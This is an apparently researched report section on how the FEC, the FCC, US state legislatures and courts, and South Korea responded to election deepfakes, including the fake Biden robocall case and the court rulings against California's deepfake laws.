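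Trump nominated two Republican lawyers, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in February 2026. The Senate Rules Committee advanced them on a party-line vote on December 1, according to Greenwood's *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (2026). The full Senate was due to vote on December 7 on a package of more than 100 nominees, including Stow and Woodson, and Greenwood thought confirmation likely. Issue One, a political reform group, welcomed the confirmation as if it had happened in a press release, *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, but published it before the vote, so the release is not evidence of the result.

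Confirmation would give the FEC four members, two from each party. Decisions would still need four votes, so any one member could block a deepfake case.

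## The US Federal Communications Commission and the fake Biden robocall

The FCC faced an easier legal question than the FEC. It had to decide whether a cloned voice counts as "artificial" under an old law on automated calls, and nobody who wrote to the agency argued that it doesn't. Punishing the man behind the New Hampshire calls has been much harder than declaring such calls illegal.

### The calls

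Steve Kramer was a veteran political consultant. He had worked for Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the Democratic nomination, although Phillips's campaign denied any part in the calls, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*. On the morning of Saturday, January 20, 2024, Kramer emailed a script to a street magician he knew who could use AI tools. The magician sent back two versions in Biden's voice just over an hour later.

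The message told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election", falsely implying that voting in Tuesday's primary would prevent them from voting in November. By 7:12 p.m. on Sunday, a calling company had placed 9,581 calls. Recipients saw the phone number of a former state Democratic chair, who was helping to run a campaign to write in Biden's name. Strangers began calling her back that evening, and she reported the robocalls to the state attorney general's office the next morning.

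Investigators traced the calls back through the companies that had handled them. The first carrier, Lingo Telecom, named Life Corp as its customer. Life named a sister company, whose client was Kramer. On February 6, 16 days after the calls, the FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls and told other carriers they could block all of Lingo's traffic if it did not deal with the problem within 48 hours. The FCC cites a February 7 reply from Life as its source for Kramer's role, so it probably had his name 17 days after the calls. The public learned his name on February 23, when the magician spoke to NBC News.

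Kramer admitted responsibility three days later. He said he had wanted to show the dangers of AI and force regulators to act. His behavior at the time doesn't fit this account very well. The morning after the calls, he sent the magician a news story about them and hinted that the magician should keep quiet. According to the magician, Kramer also said nobody could trace the calls.

### Why the ruling took 18 days

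The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent, but it doesn't define either term. In its *Declaratory Ruling* (2024), the FCC reasoned that a cloned voice is artificial because no person is speaking the words.

The FCC had done most of its legal analysis before Kramer wrote his script. When it opened its inquiry on November 16, 2023, it wrote that voice cloning appeared to fall under the 1991 law and asked for comments on that view. A federal appeals court had described artificial voices in similar terms earlier that year. On January 16, 2024, five days before the calls, 26 state attorneys general urged the FCC to confirm its reading, and no commenter opposed that reading.

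The ruling came 84 days after the inquiry began. The 18-day figure therefore reflects the FCC's preparation more than how fast it can work without it. The calls may only have brought forward a decision that was coming anyway.

The FCC was also able to act faster because it was interpreting a law rather than adding to it. The same inquiry led the FCC to propose requiring callers to disclose an AI-generated voice at the start of a call. It published this proposal in the Federal Register on September 10, 2024, 299 days after opening the inquiry, and still had to turn it into a final rule. Since the agency, the technology and the inquiry were the same in both cases, the difference in speed is probably due to the kind of decision.

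The ruling was less important to the New Hampshire case than its publicity made it seem, because Kramer's message was a recording and the 1991 law covers prerecorded voices whether or not AI made them. The FCC had already used that law in 2023 to issue a $5,134,000 fine over a robocall scheme to suppress votes in 2020.

The ruling is more useful against AI systems that hold a conversation and generate their replies during the call, because such a call may not contain a recording. The FCC rejected in advance the argument that these systems are equivalent to a live human agent. The ruling also gave state attorneys general a simpler case to prove. They could already pursue the scam that a call was promoting, as the FCC (2024) explained when it announced the ruling, but now using an AI voice without consent was itself illegal.

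However, the 1991 law regulates whether people consent to calls, not whether the calls are honest. It applies only to phone calls, so it doesn't cover a cloned voice in an online video or a television ad. Robert Weissman thanked the FCC but warned in Public Citizen's *FCC Bans Deepfake Robocalls But Can’t Solve the Larger Problem* that the ruling was "not enough to safeguard citizens and our elections".

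### A fine for the phone number

| Step | Date | Days after the calls |
|---|---|---|
| FCC orders Lingo to stop illegal traffic | February 6, 2024 | 16 |
| FCC releases its ruling on AI voices | February 8, 2024 | 18 |
| FCC proposes a $6 million fine for Kramer | May 23, 2024 | 123 |
| Lingo settles for $1 million | August 21, 2024 | 213 |
| FCC adopts the fine | September 26, 2024 | 249 |
| Jury acquits Kramer | June 13, 2025 | 509 |
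| Federal judge orders Kramer to pay three voters | November 21, 2025 | 670 |

METR estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 131 days. The FCC's ruling took about a seventh of that time, and the judgment in the voters' lawsuit took about five doubling periods.

The FCC imposed the $6 million fine under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which forbids "spoofing", or displaying a false number to defraud or cause harm. The fine did not depend on the AI ruling. Inside Global Tech (2024) noted that the agency did not accuse either Kramer or Lingo of violating the 1991 law.

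To set the fine, FCC staff checked 3,000 of the 9,581 calls and confirmed that each had shown the false number. The agency charged $1,000 per verified call, its usual rate for mass spoofing, then doubled the total because the conduct was deliberate, egregious and harmful. The FCC treated the cloned voice as evidence that Kramer meant to deceive people. It could have fined him under the same law if he had hired an impressionist instead.

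The FCC did not explain why it chose this law. Spoofing may have been easier to prove, since Kramer had told investigators that he picked the number deliberately. Because the fine was for spoofing, its date cannot be used as the date the FCC began enforcing its ruling on AI voices. There is no known FCC penalty for using an AI voice without consent.

The FCC took much longer to fine Kramer than to identify him. It proposed the fine 106 days after Life's reply and adopted it 126 days later. It had to give him a chance to respond before adopting the fine, but he never contested it. Even so, the FCC finished 40 days before the November 2024 general election, early enough to warn others.

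Lingo's case also concerned caller ID. Carriers attach a rating to each call to show how sure they are that the caller has the right to use the number. According to the FCC (2024), Lingo gave Kramer's calls the highest rating, which made it harder for other carriers to recognise them as fakes. The agency proposed a $2 million penalty and settled for $1 million and stricter checks on customers. Fortune (2024) reported that Lingo said it had followed the rules and played no part in producing the calls.

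### The trial and the voters' lawsuit

New Hampshire prosecutors announced criminal charges within a day of the proposed fine. Kramer eventually faced 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. At his trial in Laconia, he admitted making the calls and told jurors he meant them as a warning about AI. The jury acquitted him on every count.

The League of Women Voters and three voters who received the call sued Kramer, Lingo and the two calling companies in March 2024. The companies settled, while Kramer never appeared in court. A magistrate judge's *Report and Recommendation* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, 2025) advised ruling against him under the 1991 robocall law, the Voting Rights Act and two state laws on political calls. Kramer's acquittal did not prevent this, because the civil claims came under different laws and required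 a lower standard of proof.

All three voters had realised that the caller was not Biden, and all of them voted. They could still claim damages because the laws set fixed amounts whether or not a call succeeds. The robocall law provides $500, and the two state laws together provide $2,000. The magistrate recommended tripling the total to $7,500 for each voter because Kramer had acted knowingly. The district judge awarded that amount on November 21, 2025, and banned Kramer from doing the same thing anywhere in the country.

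This was the first known award of damages over the calls under the law that the FCC had interpreted, and it came 652 days after the FCC's ruling took effect. The award is weak evidence that the ruling works, since only $4,500 of the $22,500 came from the robocall law, and Kramer would probably have owed that without the ruling because his message was a recording. He also did not defend himself, so the court treated the plaintiffs' factual claims as true without a trial. The court did not settle whether private citizens can sue under that part of the Voting Rights Act, and other courts disagree on the question.

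Kramer said he would not pay and called the lawsuit a publicity stunt. "I never responded to them because I was already acquitted on 22 counts," he wrote in an email quoted by Insurance Journal (2025). He had also refused to pay the FCC's fine.

### Can the government collect the $6 million?

Kramer is not known to have paid any of the fine, and the FCC cannot force him to. On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's system of fines by 8 votes to 1, but only because the fines are not binding. The case was brought by mobile phone companies that the FCC had fined over their handling of customers' location data, and they argued that the agency had punished them without a jury trial.

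The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains what this means for someone who ignores a fine. The fine accrues no interest, and there is no penalty for not paying. The Justice Department can sue within five years of the FCC's order, which in Kramer's case means by September 2029. A jury would then hear the case from the beginning and give the FCC's findings no weight.

Loyaan Egal, who led the FCC's enforcement bureau during the Kramer investigation, later joined a law firm and co-wrote Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026). He and his colleagues wrote that a fine is "effectively unenforceable" if the Justice Department declines to sue. No such suit against Kramer is known. The department might hesitate because a jury has already acquitted him, but a second jury would decide a narrower question about a phone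 number, under a lower standard of proof.

Lingo had good reasons to settle because it needs to keep working with other carriers and with its regulator. A consultant acting alone has much less to lose by ignoring the FCC. The agency's fines may therefore work better against the companies that carry fake calls than against the people who order them.

### The proposed rule on broadcast ads

In July 2024 the FCC proposed a rule that would have required campaigns and groups advertising on political issues to disclose any use of AI in their television and radio ads. It would not have banned deepfakes. Jessica Rosenworcel, the agency's chair at the time, presented it as an extension of the FCC's decades-old disclosure practices.

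Brendan Carr, a Republican commissioner, opposed the proposal. Carr (2024) argued that Congress had given power over disclosures in political ads to the FEC alone, and that the FEC was already considering a petition on the same issues. His argument about exclusive power is strongest for ads in federal races, because the FEC does not regulate state and local campaigns, which the proposal also covered.

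The Institute for Free Speech (2024) argued that nothing in communications law gives the FCC power over AI-generated content, and objected on free-speech grounds. It pointed out that stations may not remove a candidate's ad even if the ad is false. That is a good argument against making stations judge whether ads are true, but a weaker one against requiring a disclosure, which would leave the ad on the air.

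The FEC declined to write a rule that September, although Carr had suggested that it was already handling the matter. Its own Republicans had argued that it lacked the authority. Republicans at both agencies could be right about the law, since the petition to the FEC was about fraud and the FCC's proposal was about disclosure. Neither agency ended up requiring campaigns to tell viewers anything about AI.

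The FCC did not adopt the rule before the 2024 election. Carr became its chair in January 2025, and no final rule is known to have followed by December 2026. The response time therefore cannot be calculated, but the wait has lasted more than two years.

### A request to loosen the robocall rules

On August 31, 2026, 64 days before the midterm elections, Club for Growth, a conservative group that campaigns for lower taxes, asked the FCC to let political callers use artificial or prerecorded voices on cellphones without consent. The request expressly included AI-generated voices, the subject of the FCC's earlier ruling, according to an FCC notice (2026) that invited comments until October 5. Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026) reports that the group's president wanted political speech to get the same treatment as automated calls about package deliveries and doctor's appointments.

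Granting the request would be a reversal in this report's sense, because it would remove the consent requirement for the kind of call that made the ruling famous. A campaign that displayed its own number would no longer need permission to call cellphones with a cloned voice. Kramer's scheme would still be illegal, since the ban on spoofing would still apply.

The National Consumer Law Center warned of more unwanted calls and of deepfakes that mimic recognizable voices (Rouzer, 2026, *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*). On October 7, a Democratic FCC commissioner urged the agency to reject the petition (Shepardson, 2026, *Conservative anti-tax group seeks FCC approval for AI robocalls*). In late October, Token Runner reported that an FCC spokesperson had told Reuters there were "zero plans" to act on it. No decision is known, and the 2024 ruling appears to have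 remained in force through the midterms.

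## US state election deepfake laws and the courts that blocked some of them

State legislatures wrote the campaign deepfake rules that neither federal agency would write. Five states had such laws when the fake Biden calls went out on January 21, 2024, and 20 had them by the presidential election 289 days later. Judges have since blocked all or part of the laws in California, Hawaii and Montana. No one is known to have paid a fine or gone to jail under any state's election deepfake law.

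### Counting the laws

Texas passed the first law in June 2019 and California followed in October, according to Public Citizen's *Tracker*, a table of state bills on election deepfakes. Minnesota, Washington and Michigan acted in 2023. In May 2024 Public Citizen (2024) announced that Alabama had become the fifteenth state, and that ten of the fifteen had passed their laws in the previous four months. Counting each state once, from the month of its first law, the tracker gives these totals:

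| By | States that had passed a law |
|---|---|
| End of 2019 | 2 |
| End of 2023 | 5 |
| Mid-May 2024 | 15 |
| Election day, November 5, 2024 | 20 |
| January 2025 | 21 |
| July 2025 | 28 |
| June 2026 | 33 |

Some legislators had started before the robocalls, so the calls do not explain all of the rush in 2024. Wisconsin's legislators introduced a bill in November 2023. New Hampshire, where the calls took place, had no such law at the time and passed one that summer. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Elections* (Hooshidary and Kuckuk, 2024) dates the law to June, while Public Citizen dates it to August, so the state took between four and seven months to pass it.

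Other totals differ, partly because some trackers keep counting laws that have lapsed. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* gives 28 states in January 2026. That includes Massachusetts, which passed its law on November 20, 2024, 15 days after the election, with a clause repealing it 73 days later. Ballotpedia's total had reached 33 by July 2026, but Ryan (2026), in *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*, notes that the Massachusetts and Hawaii laws no longer applied. Without them the total is 31. The Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026) reports that the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which does research for state lawmakers, also counted 31 in June, though it may not have counted the same states.

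The trackers also differ in which laws they count. Public Citizen lists bills on AI fakes of candidates that damage their reputations and deceive voters. Ballotpedia counts any law on deepfakes in political communications. WashU Law's *Regulating AI in Political Media* includes New Jersey's criminal law on deepfakes in general, which Public Citizen leaves out. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley Rein, is broader still. It includes laws that give people rights over their own face and voice, so it covers Virginia, whose governor vetoed two election deepfake bills in March 2025.

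### Labels and bans

Most of these are disclosure laws, which allow deepfakes if they are labelled. NCSL put 28 of the 31 states it counted in this group and classed only Maryland, Minnesota and Texas as having prohibitions. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also classes Oregon as having a prohibition.

Many laws apply only for a set period before an election, most often 90 days. Texas's period is 30 days, while Washington requires labels all year. A short period restricts less speech, which should make a law easier to defend in court, but it also lets campaigns publish fakes before the period begins.

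The required labels also vary, and some states specify the wording and font size. Colorado also requires the metadata, hidden information stored in the image or video file, to record which tool made the deepfake and when. A journalist could check this even if someone had cropped out the visible label.

Penalties range from small fines to prison. Hooshidary and Kuckuk found that New Mexico and Utah fine offenders $1,000 per violation, while Colorado can charge 10% of what the offender spent promoting the deepfake. Texas allows up to a year in jail. In most states, a candidate shown in a deepfake can ask a court to stop its publication. Alabama lets defendants recover their legal costs from anyone who brings a frivolous case, which matters because a politician might claim a genuine recording is fake and sue over it.

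The usual exemptions protect satire, news reports about deepfakes, and broadcasters or websites that only carry someone else's material.

The older definitions show how hard it was to predict the technology. Texas's 2019 law defines a deepfake as a video, so it is unclear whether it covers a cloned voice on a phone call. Idaho's and Washington's laws refer to "generative adversarial network techniques", an older method of making fakes. Hooshidary and Kuckuk warn that this wording may not cover content made with newer methods, but both laws add "or other digital technology", which seems broad enough to include it. California's older definition of deceptive media does not mention technology, so it may also cover fakes edited by hand.

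### Louisiana and Maryland in 2026

Louisiana's legislature passed two election deepfake bills in 2024, and the governor vetoed both that June. Two years later the state enacted a law requiring a clear warning on certain ads that urge people to vote for or against someone and use AI to depict a candidate falsely. If an unlabelled ad damages a candidate's reputation or deceives voters, the person responsible faces up to two years in prison and a $2,000 fine. The local district attorney usually decides whether to bring charges. A separate law, passed in May 2026, requires campaign calls that clone a public figure's voice to disclose this at the start, with civil fines of up to $2,500 for a first violation.

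The law on ads excludes candidates for federal office. *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026) describes an ad from Louisiana's 2026 Republican primary for the US Senate that showed a candidate busing undocumented immigrants to polling places. The new law still doesn't require a label on a similar ad about a US Senate candidate. The FEC doesn't require one either, so the exclusion leaves the races that attract the most national attention without a labeling requirement.

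Maryland banned deceptive election deepfakes after bills failed in 2024 and 2025. Since June 1, 2026, it has been a crime to knowingly or recklessly use a realistic deepfake to produce materially false information with an aim such as influencing how someone votes. Labelling the deepfake is not a defence. The maximum penalty is a $5,000 fine and five years in prison.

But convictions may be difficult to get, because prosecutors must also prove actual or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition, and the law does not define harm. Misleading people about a candidate is not automatically enough. The law may be more useful against false information about voting itself, which the state's top election administrator must publicly correct. The administrator can also ask a court to order its removal, but not from an online service hosting someone else's post.

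### California's 15-day law

On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name "Mr Reagan", posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad. A cloned voice called Harris "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared the video that day, and his post received more than 100 million views. Two days later California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wrote on X that manipulating a voice in this way should be illegal.

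Newsom signed two bills on election deepfakes on September 17, 53 days after Kohls's video appeared, and a third bill also became law that month. The 53 days don't show how fast California can legislate, because at least one of those two bills was written long before the video. Kohls's lawyers cite a version of AB 2655 dated February 14, 163 days before the video appeared.

| Law | Who it covers | Main requirement | Took effect | What happened to it |
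|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2839 | Anyone who knowingly distributes certain election deepfakes | A ban, with labels required on satire | September 17, 2024 | Judge blocked most of it on October 2, 2024, and ruled all of it unconstitutional on August 29, 2025 |
| AB 2655 | Large online platforms | Remove or label deepfakes and let users report them | January 1, 2025 | Judge ruled on August 20, 2025, that federal law overrides it |
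| AB 2355 | Political committees | Label AI-made ads | January 1, 2025 | Not part of the lawsuit |

AB 2839 was the only one of the three that could affect the November 2024 election. It applied for 120 days before any California election and, in some cases, for 60 days afterwards. It banned realistic digital fakes that were reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances, or to undermine confidence in the result. Anyone who received such a fake could sue whoever distributed it.

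Kohls's lawyers say in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) that he sued minutes after Newsom signed the bills. Judge John Mendez ruled on the request for an injunction without a hearing. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), dated October 2, blocked the state from enforcing nearly all of AB 2839, 15 days after the law took effect and 34 days before the election. California did not appeal the injunction.

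The one part Mendez left in place required spoken disclosures in audio recordings, at the start, at the end and every two minutes. That requirement was narrow, because it applied to candidates who published deepfakes of themselves.

### The First Amendment ruling

US courts apply "strict scrutiny", their most demanding test, to laws that restrict political speech because of its content. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and that a less restrictive law would not be enough. California accepted that this test applied to its ban. Mendez agreed that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, and cited the fake Biden calls as an example. The dispute was therefore mostly about whether a less restrictive law would have been enough.

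The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's final decision, *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), suggests several alternatives to the law. California could have banned only lies about when, where and how to vote. It could have required proof that a fake had interfered with voters, or allowed only the candidates it harmed to sue. It could also have relied on fact-checking and other replies.

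California's expert testified that deepfakes spread too quickly for governments to counter them. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to posts, and to Grok, X's chatbot. Judge Mendez decided that the state had not shown such corrections to be inadequate.

That conclusion is least convincing for a fake that appears the night before a vote, when there may not be time to expose it. The 2024 order quotes a 1927 Supreme Court opinion in which more speech is preferable to enforced silence "if there be time" to expose a falsehood. But California would have had a stronger argument if its law had covered only the last few days, because campaigns and journalists usually have time to reply over 120 days.

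Mendez also objected that the law punished deepfakes that harm a candidate but allowed those that flatter one, which he treated as viewpoint discrimination. Legislators could avoid this by banning flattering deepfakes too, but that would restrict more speech, which could worsen another constitutional problem.

California mainly argued that deepfakes are deliberate lies that cause "specific tangible harms" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). The state compared them to defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment does not protect. Judge Mendez answered that fraud requires someone to have relied on the lie or suffered an injury, whereas AB 2839, the state's election deepfake law, required only that harm be "reasonably likely". AB 2839 also let almost anyone sue, even over a repost, while defamation law allows only the people harmed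 to sue.

The state's second reply was that Kohls had nothing to fear, because nobody would mistake parody for a real recording. This was hard to reconcile with its earlier argument that a voter might have believed the Harris video was real. At the hearing on August 5, 2025, the state's lawyer took no position on whether the law covered that video. Mendez cited this as evidence that the law was unconstitutionally vague. If the state could not say whether the law covered the video the governor had complained about, other people making parodies could not be expected to know whether it covered theirs.

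The labeling requirement also failed in court. Satire had to carry a disclaimer for the full length of the video, in text at least as large as any other text on screen. The disclaimer would have filled the frame of Kohls's video. Mendez wrote that a compulsory label "would kill the joke". California offered to drop the size requirement, but without the ban, the label rule would have applied to satire and not to more harmful fakes.

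In 2024 Mendez wrote that a narrower labelling rule might be constitutional, but his 2025 ruling was less encouraging for states that require disclosure. It held that strict scrutiny applies even to factual labels on political speech like this, and it struck down the audio rule he had previously spared.

The final injunction is narrower than the first, and the order gives no reason for the change. The injunction bars enforcement of AB 2839 only against Kohls, the satirical website The Babylon Bee, and Kelly Chang Rickert, another creator of political humor, although Ballotpedia describes it as permanently blocking the state from enforcing the law. As written, it also binds only state officials and people working with them, so it does not stop a private citizen from suing someone else under the law. Any such suit would probably face the same constitutional objections.

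### Section 230 and the platform law

AB 2655 failed for a different reason. It conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Section 230 usually protects a website that hosts a deepfake, but not the person who made it.

AB 2655 would have let candidates, election officials and prosecutors seek court orders against large platforms that failed to remove or label certain deepfakes. X and the video platform Rumble argued that this would punish them for other people's posts. The law never operated in practice. The state agreed in November 2024 not to enforce it for the time being, and the agreement was extended twice, according to the docket in Pollard's *Case* (2025).

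Mendez ruled for the two companies at the August 5 hearing. *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) followed on August 20, 337 days after Newsom signed the bill. The order also relies on a part of Section 230 that protects services when they give people the technical means to block material. This part was relevant because AB 2655 required platforms to offer a way to report deepfakes, and providing a reporting tool is harder to describe as publishing than deciding to remove a post.

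In its judgment, the court did not decide whether AB 2655 violated the First Amendment. California then agreed not to enforce the law against any online service that Section 230 covers, according to a filing from Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative legal group that represented Rumble and The Babylon Bee. Since AB 2655 regulates only platforms, the agreement left almost no one subject to it.

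California appealed on September 19, 2025, and asked the Ninth Circuit appeals court in January 2026 to reinstate the law, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026) lists only issues concerning AB 2655, so the state appears to have accepted defeat on AB 2839. No decision on the appeal is known as of December 2026.

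### Hawaii, Minnesota and Montana

The Babylon Bee also challenged Hawaii's law, enacted in July 2024, and a federal court ruled against the state on January 30, 2026. The law lasted through the 2024 elections but ended 277 days before the 2026 midterms. The Wiley Rein guide attributes the California and Hawaii defeats to the laws' failure to exempt satire. That oversimplifies the California case, because AB 2839 exempted labelled satire and Mendez had several other objections.

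Minnesota's law is in some ways stricter than California's. It bans unauthorized deepfakes of candidates circulated to injure a candidate or influence an election, even if they are labeled. Kohls and a Republican state representative, Mary Franson, sued on September 27, 2024, ten days after the California case began. Nearly two years later, MultiState still listed Minnesota's ban as in effect and named only California and Hawaii as states where courts had blocked enforcement. No ruling striking down Minnesota's law is known. Mendez's reasoning could be used to challenge it, but a district judge in California cannot bind courts in other states.

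A judge found Montana's deepfake law likely unconstitutional, which suggests that disclosure laws in other states could also be vulnerable. The law took effect on October 1, 2025, and requires disclaimers on negative political ads with AI-generated content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). A political committee called Accountability in State Government sent out flyers with photographs of candidates altered to include pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three of the candidates complained to the state's campaign regulator, who wrote to the committee on April 29, 2026, to say that an investigation had begun.

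The committee and its treasurer, former legislator Dan Bartel, sued a week later. The regulator then said he would dismiss the complaints, but the judge ruled that this did not end the case. On September 16, 48 days before the midterms, the judge granted a preliminary injunction, finding that the law restricted speech by content and viewpoint and was not narrow enough. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, a summary of the case, notes that the order protects only the two plaintiffs. The state can still enforce the law against other people, but they can now cite the ruling in their defence. Because the injunction is preliminary, the judge could still reach a different decision.

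Legislatures have kept passing election deepfake laws despite these rulings. Five states passed their first such laws in 2026. One was Vermont, where a Senate committee had a copy of Mendez's 2025 order on file in January and the law passed in March.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

The plaintiffs in all these cases were private citizens, campaign groups and companies. AI Challenge Watch, which also follows a Justice Department task force on state AI laws, lists the Montana case as a private challenge. The federal government is not known to have sued over any election deepfake law. Congress had not set a national standard by October 2026, so the only federal statute that has displaced one of these laws is Section 230, which predates deepfakes.

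That could change if Congress passed a general ban on state AI laws, depending largely on the wording. Such a ban would probably reach Michigan's law, which covers only media made with AI. California's older law might survive because it does not mention AI.

### Who has faced penalties

In September 2024, Hooshidary and Kuckuk wrote that no state's law had been widely tested in court. Most of the tests since then have been challenges to the laws. Texas's statute is more than seven years old and has led to no known conviction. New Hampshire's failed prosecution of Steve Kramer relied on older laws.

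The available figures don't show whether the lack of penalties means campaigns are obeying the rules. By early September 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found at least 164 ads in the 2026 campaign that were made or enhanced with AI. About seven in ten carried no AI disclosure, but many of those may have been legal, because the count includes harmless uses of AI and covers states and races where no law requires a label.

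Candidates began filing more formal complaints in the autumn of 2026. Texas's lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, ran AI-generated ads that showed his Democratic opponent, Vikki Goodwin, at a football game in a shirt reading "taxes" instead of "Texas". Goodwin filed a criminal complaint in September. Patrick's campaign removed the ads and called the video an "obvious parody".

Goodwin's complaint depends on how Texas counts its 30-day window. If the window is counted back from election day, November 3, it opened on October 4, after she complained. Goodwin argues that it should open 30 days before early voting starts. Her reading makes practical sense, since a law meant to protect voters should cover the period before they begin to vote. But courts tend to read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. No charge is known to have followed.

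Walker also points to a dispute in Arizona's East Valley, near Phoenix, that could test the state's law. The law bans deceptive AI content about candidates in the 90 days before an election unless the content is clearly labeled. No penalty is known in that case either.

Other candidates sent warning letters. In Wisconsin, lawyers for Rebecca Cooke, a Democratic candidate for Congress, told Representative Derrick Van Orden on September 30 to stop posting AI videos that attributed false statements to her. One of the videos had been online since August. Van Orden replied with an AI-generated duck yelling "cease and desist". In North Carolina, a Democratic challenger sent a similar letter to State Senator Michael Lee, although the state has no law against using AI in campaign ads.

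## South Korea's 90-day ban on election deepfakes

South Korea's National Assembly banned election deepfakes on December 20, 2023, 32 days before the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire. In the 90 days before an election, nobody may campaign with realistic AI-made media, even if it is labeled. The country's election commission has since asked websites and platforms to delete more than 20,000 posts, but there is no known conviction under the ban itself.

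### An official avatar and fake endorsements

In the 2022 presidential campaign, the conservative People Power Party (PPP) released videos of "AI Yoon Suk Yeol", an avatar of its candidate that gave cheeky answers to questions from the public. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026), the series was popular with voters in their 20s and 30s, and people mostly saw such videos as an innovative campaign tool. The National Election Commission, which runs elections and polices campaigning, issued a standard for such videos on January 12, 2022. Campaigns could use deepfakes if they labelled them and avoided falsehood and slander, as 김 reported in a Korean legal newspaper.

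Local elections followed that June. Some PPP candidates used an avatar of Yoon, by then president, to make it look as if he was endorsing them. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, the commission could do little because the election law set no penalties for such videos. The legal gap may have been narrower than that. Open Net Korea's *Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions* (2025) points out that, even before the ban, the commission had said the existing offence of spreading false information could cover deepfakes with false content.

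The fake endorsements are the best trigger for timing the law, though the exact date of the first one is unknown. Counted from June 2022, the response took 538 to 567 days, longer than the FEC spent on its petition. Almost all of that time passed before lawmakers began discussing a bill in committee.

### From labels to a ban

The Assembly's special committee on political reform took up the issue in November 2023, with a parliamentary election due the following April. At first its members leaned towards allowing AI-made campaign material if it was labelled, and they discussed how AI could make campaigns cheaper. Jang Dong-hyeok, a PPP committee member, objected that fake videos were hard to define in law and easy to abuse. His argument helped turn the committee towards a ban.

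Talks broke down on November 24, and someone raised the possibility of dropping the bill. Ten days later, a subcommittee unanimously agreed on a compromise that would let campaigns use labelled deepfakes except close to an election, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Deepfake Election Campaign' Ban Law Passes Subcommittee of Political Reform Special Committee*. The full Assembly passed the bill 26 days after the talks failed.

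The ban did not entirely solve the problem Jang had raised, because officials still have to decide whether a clip looks real enough to fall under the ban and whether its maker was campaigning. Kim Young-bae, the subcommittee's chairman, said the election commission would decide whether someone was campaigning by the criteria it already used for other campaign material.

The committee took the 90-day period from an older election rule, which bars South Korean lawmakers from holding meetings to report on their own work in the 90 days before an election. The committee had also looked at shorter deepfake bans in California (60 days) and Texas (30 days). Using the same period as the older rule made the law easier for campaigns to remember, but the choice apparently had little to do with how quickly deepfakes spread or how long it takes to expose them.

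A full 90-day ban before the April 10, 2024 election would have started on January 11. The ban started on January 29 because that was the law's effective date, an official explained in Asia Business Daily's *Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns from the 29th*. It therefore covered 72 days instead of 90.

### What the law forbids

The new Article 82-8 of the Public Official Election Act covers "virtual sounds, images, or videos that are difficult to distinguish from reality", in Open Net Korea's translation. From 90 days before the vote until election day, nobody may make, edit, distribute, show or post such material for campaigning. The penalty is up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won (roughly $6,800 to $34,000).

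This wording covers more than deepfakes, because the material does not have to imitate a real person. For example, it covers a realistic AI newsreader who praises a candidate. Candidates may not use avatars of themselves either, so a new "AI Yoon" would be illegal during those 90 days.

Outside the 90-day period, election deepfakes are legal if they are labelled, and omitting the label can bring a fine of up to 10 million won. Asia Business Daily's *From Next Year's General Election, 'Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns'* adds that the law increased the penalties for spreading false information through unlabelled deepfakes.

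### Ten thousand posts

The number of posts that the commission considered illegal rose 27-fold between the first two national elections under the law.

| Election | Illegal AI-made posts found | People police investigated | People police referred to prosecutors |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024, parliamentary | 388 | Not known | Not known |
| June 2025, presidential | 10,510 | 26 | 3 |
| June 2026, local | 10,319 a week before the vote | 87 | 26 |

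The 2024 and 2025 counts are interior ministry figures reported in *Over 10,000 ‘AI·deepfake illegal election materials’ proliferated during the presidential election* (Ahn, 2026). Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations* gives the 2026 count, which covers deletion requests up to May 27. No final total for 2026 is known. The count was 8,832 on May 20, so it grew by about 212 a day over the next week. At that rate it would have passed the 2025 total on May 28 and reached about 11,800 by the vote on June 3.

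These figures count the posts that officials found and judged illegal. Because a clip that many accounts repost can lead to many deletion requests, the figures don't measure how many different fakes people made. They also don't measure how many voters saw or believed a post, and they omit most of what people share in private groups on messaging apps such as KakaoTalk.

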